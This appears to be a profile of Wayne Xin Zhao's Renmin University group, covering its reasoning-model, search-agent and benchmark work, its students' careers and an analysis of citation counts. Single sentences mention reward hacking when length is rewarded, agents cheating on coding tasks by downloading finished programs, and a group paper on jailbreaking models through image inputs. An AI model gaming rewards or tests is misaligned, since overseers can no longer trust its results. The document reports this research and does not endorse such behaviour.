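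In a second experiment, Yingqian Min and the others tried to depend less on copying. They started with 1,100 borrowed solutions, let the model attempt hard problems up to 20 times each, and added 1,800 of its own correct solutions to the training data. Its AIME score rose from 33.3% to 40.0%, a difference of only two problems on the 30-problem exam, but its GPQA score also rose, from 48.0% to 56.1%.

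The results support the guess that a few thousand examples can bring out long reasoning in an already capable model. They don't show how to create that reasoning, since the examples came from companies that had already done so. DeepSeek published a way to create it in January 2025 with its R1 model, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a simple program can compute the reward.

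Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, then tested which settings make this kind of training work, and wrote that they claimed no novelty. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model did better when it:

- made 64 attempts at each problem instead of 8
- learned only from attempts by its current version
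- sampled its words more randomly, as long as the text still made sense

Answers grew longer as the model improved, but Zhipeng Chen and colleagues concluded that length was a result of better reasoning, not its cause. They warned that rewarding length directly can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without improving at the task. Their best system, a 32-billion-parameter model that had also learned to use external tools, scored 86.7% on AIME 2024.

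### Learning to search

Long reasoning does not help much when a model lacks the necessary facts. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, used reinforcement learning to teach small models to look things up while they reason. When the model writes a search query, the system pauses it, inserts the documents it finds and lets the model continue. Huatong Song and Jinhao Jiang trained it in two stages:

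1. On 350 questions, the model earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for using the correct format. Its answer did not affect the reward.
2. On about 8,100 questions, it earned nothing for searching, up to 1 for the answer and −2 for breaking the format.

The answer reward is 2 × (words in common) / (words in the model's answer + words in the right answer). If the right answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "the physicist Marie Curie", the reward is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or 0.67. This rewards short, exact answers. The training calculation leaves out the retrieved text so the model doesn't learn to imitate text it didn't write.

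The HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA benchmarks contain questions that require several facts in sequence, such as which party the politician who opened a certain building belonged to. The best version of R1-Searcher, built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, got 75.0% right on HotpotQA, according to an LLM judge, compared with 50.6% for the strongest earlier method, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the scores were 65.0% and 53.4%.

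Both of those datasets supplied training questions. On two datasets that did not, R1-Searcher scored slightly higher than the larger system on one (31.4% against 30.2%) and the same on the other (54.4%). Its big improvements were therefore on the kinds of question it had practised, though matching a larger system on unfamiliar questions is a good result for a small model, and Song and colleagues describe it as strong generalization. The rewards don't penalize needless searches, so the model learns to search usefully more than to judge when a search is necessary. *Search-R1* (2025), from another group, came out in the same month with a similar idea.

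### OlymMATH

By spring 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was scoring 92% on AIME 2024, so that exam could no longer separate the best models. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min et al., 2025) introduced a harder test, OlymMATH, with 100 "easy" problems at about AIME level and 100 hard ones. Haoxiang Sun and colleagues took the problems from printed Chinese magazines and textbooks to reduce the chance that models had seen them online, and translated them into English. At least two prize-winners from mathematics competitions checked each problem.

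| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o3-mini (high) | Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 87.3% | 92.0% |
| OlymMATH easy, English | 79.6% | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| OlymMATH hard, English | 19.5% | 31.2% | 58.4% |

Models that scored close together on AIME scored further apart on the hard set. Gemini's 58.4% is still the highest score in the paper's later revision, but it dates from spring 2025. Far stronger models have come out since, so it doesn't show what current models can do.

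Most models did worse in Chinese, sometimes much worse. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output scored 16.9% on the hard set in English and 5.8% in Chinese. Some of that gap arose because responses marked wrong in Chinese were more likely to lack a final answer that the grading program could read.

A model can also reach a correct numerical answer through bad reasoning. In one problem, o3-mini assumed that two sides of a figure were equal because the figure looked symmetrical, and never proved that this gave the best result. The revision therefore adds 150 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The best of three small, specialized models proved 14% of them with 32 attempts at each problem, compared with 78% on an older test. The low score reflects both the problems' difficulty and the model's failure to produce readable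 code in 62% of its attempts, mainly because it ran out of space.

### Agents

In 2026 the group's work moved towards agents that carry out long tasks. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), lead authors Guoxin Chen and Jie Chen and their colleagues built AiScientist, a team of agents that turns a research description into a working machine-learning system. The agents keep plans, code and results in shared files so that one can continue another's work. In one example, the system kept improving its result on a competition-style task for 23 hours.

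Training agents for such work requires many long tasks that a computer can grade. *DeNovoSWE* (2026) creates them from existing software on GitHub. The agent receives a project's documentation and must write the whole program from scratch in an isolated environment. The system then adds unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour, and runs them on the agent's code. Each task records the name of the published package so that the system can enforce rules against cheating, presumably by stopping the agent from downloading the finished program.

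Unit tests are more objective than an LLM's opinion, but they can only find the faults that someone thought to test for. Blocking a download also can't prevent leakage from pre-training, since the original code is public and a model may already have been trained on it. Zhou and Zhu studied this kind of leak in 2023.

*ClawGym* (2026) does something similar for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works with a user's files and software. It provides 13,500 artificial tasks and a separate test of 200 tasks that people and LLMs reviewed. After training on successful examples, Qwen3-8B improved by 43.5% on that test and by 38.9% on PinchBench, a public benchmark. The PinchBench result is better evidence because the 200 test tasks came from the same collection as the training tasks.

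## Students, citations and public role

Students led most of the experiments described above, and some now work for a company whose models the group builds on. The journal version of the survey ends with biographies of its 23 authors. Three are senior professors: Zhao, Ji-Rong Wen, and Jian-Yun Nie of the Université de Montréal, who has written papers with Zhao since 2012. The other 20 are current or former students. In early 2026, 11 were PhD candidates at the Gaoling School and nine had left.

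| Former student | Position in early 2026 | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Kun Zhou | Postdoctoral researcher, University of California San Diego | World models, which predict how a situation will change |
| Junyi Li | Postdoctoral researcher, City University of Hong Kong | Trustworthy AI agents |
| Yupeng Hou | PhD student, University of California San Diego | Recommendation |
| Peiyu Liu | Assistant professor, University of International Business and Economics | Making models smaller |
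| Tianyi Tang | Qwen team, Alibaba | Alignment |
| Beichen Zhang | Tongyi Lab, Alibaba | Reasoning |
| Yushuo Chen | Tongyi Lab, Alibaba | Software for reinforcement learning |
| Chen Yang | Nanbeige Lab | Post-training |
| Junjie Zhang | Not given | Language models and recommendation |

Alibaba employs three of the nine, and the group has relied heavily on the company's Qwen models, including in the slow-thinking experiments and YuLan-Mini. Tang, a former member, worked on Qwen2.5, QwQ and Qwen3, and so helped make some of the models the group used in its later experiments. Alibaba releases many of these models openly, so the group needed no special access.

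Zhao did not necessarily supervise all 20 students. The journal biographies name Zhao as the supervisor or adviser of Tang and Hou, and Zhou, in *Kun Zhou (周昆)*, names Zhao and Wen as joint supervisors. For most of the others, the evidence shows only that they belonged to the group. The AI Box news page announces papers by 18 of the 20 as the work of its students, but doesn't name their supervisors. It leaves out Zikang Liu and Yushuo Chen, though Chen's biography describes Chen as a core developer of RecBole, the group's recommendation toolkit.

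Little is recorded about moves since then. Zhou was still in San Diego in June 2026. Junyi Li's page in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Junyi Li 0001*) lists the National University of Singapore as well as City University, without dates. It dates Li's second doctorate, from Montréal, to 2025, while the journal biography appears to date both doctorates to 2024.

### Students as lead authors

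Each item on the AI Box news page announces an accepted paper under one person's name, nearly always a student's. The page lists 23 papers for conferences in 2025, under the names of 15 students. Judging by the titles, six are about recommendation, five are about search and retrieval, and twelve are about language models more generally, including models that also process images. The group has thus continued its older work on recommendation and search since taking up LLMs, although LLMs now appear in much of that work too.

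Ruiyang Ren, who has three papers on the 2025 list, has worked in all of these areas. In 2020 Ren was first author of a paper on sequential recommendation. In 2021 Ren co-authored RocketQA and was joint first author of another paper on finding passages that answer a question. The 2025 papers apply LLMs to search, for example by having a model rerank the results. In early 2026 Ren was still a PhD candidate and had added medical reasoning to these interests.

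Internships connect the students to companies. Zhou interned at Meituan from December 2019 to May 2021, and both of Zhou's mentors there co-authored S3-Rec, which the team tested partly on Meituan's purchase records. Zhou then went to iFlytek, and was interning at Microsoft Research Asia when the first version of the survey came out in March 2023. These internships are especially useful for recommendation research because companies hold the records of what people buy. Renmin's profile of Zhao also mentions funding from several companies and the National Natural Science Foundation of China.

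### Zhao's citation record

According to the journal biography, by early 2026 Zhao had published more than 200 papers in leading conferences and journals and had over 45,000 citations on Google Scholar. Rankless' profile *Wayne Xin Zhao*, which draws on the open database OpenAlex, lists 463 papers and about 17,500 citations, as well as a narrower count of 95 papers and about 2,700 citations.

Much of the difference comes from what each service counts as a citation. Google Scholar searches the web for academic writing and includes many preprints, theses and books. OpenAlex usually finds fewer citing documents. The narrower Rankless figure includes only citations from indexed papers that have themselves been cited. If a new master's thesis cites S3-Rec, Google Scholar may add one to Zhao's total within weeks, but the narrower figure won't include that citation unless the thesis is indexed and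 then cited.

Zhao's paper count also depends on what is included. His page on the bibliography site CSAuthors lists at least 375 papers from 2010 to 2025. It often counts a preprint and the later conference paper separately, as with YuLan-Mini, and it has two entries for one 2024 conference paper, "EulerFormer". The biography's figure of 200 covers only leading conferences and journals.

Rankless lists *SHILAP Revista de lepidopterología*, a journal about butterflies and moths, among the places where Zhao has published, which is almost certainly a database error. Zhao's common name could also lead to miscounts. The ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing, includes papers signed "Xin Zhao" on its *Wayne Xin Zhao* page. It separates Zhao from a Xin Zhao at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has another page for a Xin Zhao whose identity is unverified. Merging these people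 would inflate Zhao's total, while missing the papers signed without "Wayne" would reduce it.

The biographies suggest that the survey accounted for at most about 22% of Zhao's 45,000 citations. Yingqian Min, one of the survey's authors, had "more than 9,000" citations on Google Scholar, which should include every citation to the survey. If Min's total was below 10,000, the survey's share was at most 10,000 / 45,000. This assumes that Min and Zhao checked their totals at about the same time and that Min's profile included the survey.

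The true share is probably not far below that limit, because most of Min's other prominent papers date from late 2024 or after and have had less time to be cited. Even so, well over three-quarters of Zhao's citations came from other work. Zhao already had a substantial record before the survey and was on Elsevier's 2020 list of highly cited Chinese researchers.

The estimate works only because both numbers come from Google Scholar. The website Awesome LLM Papers lists 1,202 citations for the survey by Zhao and colleagues, without naming its database. Dividing that figure by Zhao's Google Scholar total would put the survey's share below 3%, which is almost certainly far too low.

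### One survey, 22 authors

Each citation of the arXiv survey counts in full for all 22 of its authors. This moderately changes the citation total of a professor with hundreds of papers, but it can completely change a student's. The table uses the rounded numbers in the biographies, and the last column assumes, for illustration, that the survey had 8,000 citations.

| Author | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper | Without the survey |
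|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | 200 | 45,000 | 225 | 186 |
| Kun Zhou | 40 | 16,000 | 400 | 205 |
| Zhipeng Chen | 20 | 9,800 | 490 | 95 |

Chen, a PhD candidate, appears to have more than twice as many citations per paper as Zhao because of the survey, without which Zhao's average is higher. Chen's citation total is very weak evidence of the quality of Chen's own reinforcement learning experiments, which may be excellent. It also doesn't measure how much work each author did on the survey, since they all get the same credit.

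The h-index is less sensitive to a single famous paper. It is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 50, 8, 5, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3, because the top three papers each have at least three citations but the fourth has fewer than four. If the first paper had 9,000 citations instead of 50, the h-index would still be 3.

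According to their biographies, Junyi Li has over 11,000 citations and an h-index of 24, while Nie has over 31,000 and an h-index of 66, so Nie has many more well-cited papers. But the h-index favours long careers and, like the citation total, gives every co-author full credit. Li is a recent graduate and Nie finished a doctorate in 1990, so the gap between their figures reflects time more than quality.

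Neither measure records why people cite a paper. An author may cite the survey for its own analysis or as a convenient reference for the opening sentence of an article on LLMs. Some citations also give the wrong people credit. A writer who takes Jason Wei's definition of emergent abilities from the survey, and cites only the survey, credits 22 other people with his wording. High citation counts are good evidence that researchers found the survey useful, but much weaker evidence that it contains important discoveries, which a useful survey doesn't need.

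### Prizes and professional posts

The profile by Renmin University of China lists a long series of honours besides the ECIR award. Several are for younger researchers:

- a young scientist award from the China Computer Federation (CCF) and the IEEE Computer Society
- the youth category of the Wu Wenjun AI award
- selection as a young scientist by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- a place in the China Association for Science and Technology's programme for young talent

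The profile gives no years for these, so it doesn't show which came before the survey. It does give years for the prizes Zhao won as a doctoral student, including a Google fellowship in 2011 and a Microsoft Research Asia fellowship in 2012. Zhou won the Microsoft fellowship ten years later.

Two of the awards for individual papers are for work on recommendation. In 2017 the Asia Information Retrieval Societies Conference gave its best paper award to a paper by Xu Chen, Zhao and others on predicting users' ratings from written reviews and product photographs. Another of Zhao's papers was runner-up for best short paper that year at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management.

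According to the profile, Zhao is deputy director of the youth committee of the Chinese Information Processing Society of China, an association of language technology researchers, and a standing member of its committee on social media processing. At the CCF, Zhao sits on the scientific committee of the National Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. As an undergraduate in 2007, Zhao won a top prize in Heilongjiang province's programming contest.

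These posts may have ended. The profile advertises places for master's students starting in September 2024, but its list of papers stops in 2021, so only parts of it have been updated. It gives no dates for the society posts or for Zhao's role as associate editor of a journal on Asian language processing, now called TALLIP. The conference service it lists runs from 2017 to 2021 and includes senior committee roles at SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval, and at the large AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI. People in these roles oversee other reviewers and help decide which papers to accept.

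A University of Queensland publication list includes a paper describing a SIGIR 2026 workshop on using LLMs to build user profiles for search and recommendation. Zhao is one of the paper's eight authors, presumably as a workshop organizer. Zhao also co-authored descriptions of workshops on related subjects at the Web Conference in 2024 and 2025. Much of this conference work is still in the field where Zhao was already known before LLMs.

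According to the profile, Zhao teaches two undergraduate courses, one on AI and Python programming and one introducing natural language processing. The textbook and the group's open code reach far more people. In November 2025 RUCAIBox's GitHub page had 128 repositories, although some are copies of projects that members keep under their own names. By late May 2026, 12,164 users had starred the survey's repository and 937 had made their own copies, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software. A star is only a bookmark, so it doesn't show that anyone has read the survey. The repository had not changed since March 2025, a year before version 18 of the survey. The current text is available from arXiv or the journal.

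Neither the university profile nor the journal biography lists any post in AI safety policy or governance, or any talks or interviews on the subject. Members of the group have done technical research on safety, including a 2024 paper led by Yifan Li on getting models to break their own safety rules (jailbreaking) by exploiting weaknesses in how they handle images. In the journal survey, Zhao and 22 co-authors briefly warn that people may lose the capacity to oversee superintelligent AI. With that many authors, the warning is weak evidence of what Zhao personally thinks governments or companies should do about it.
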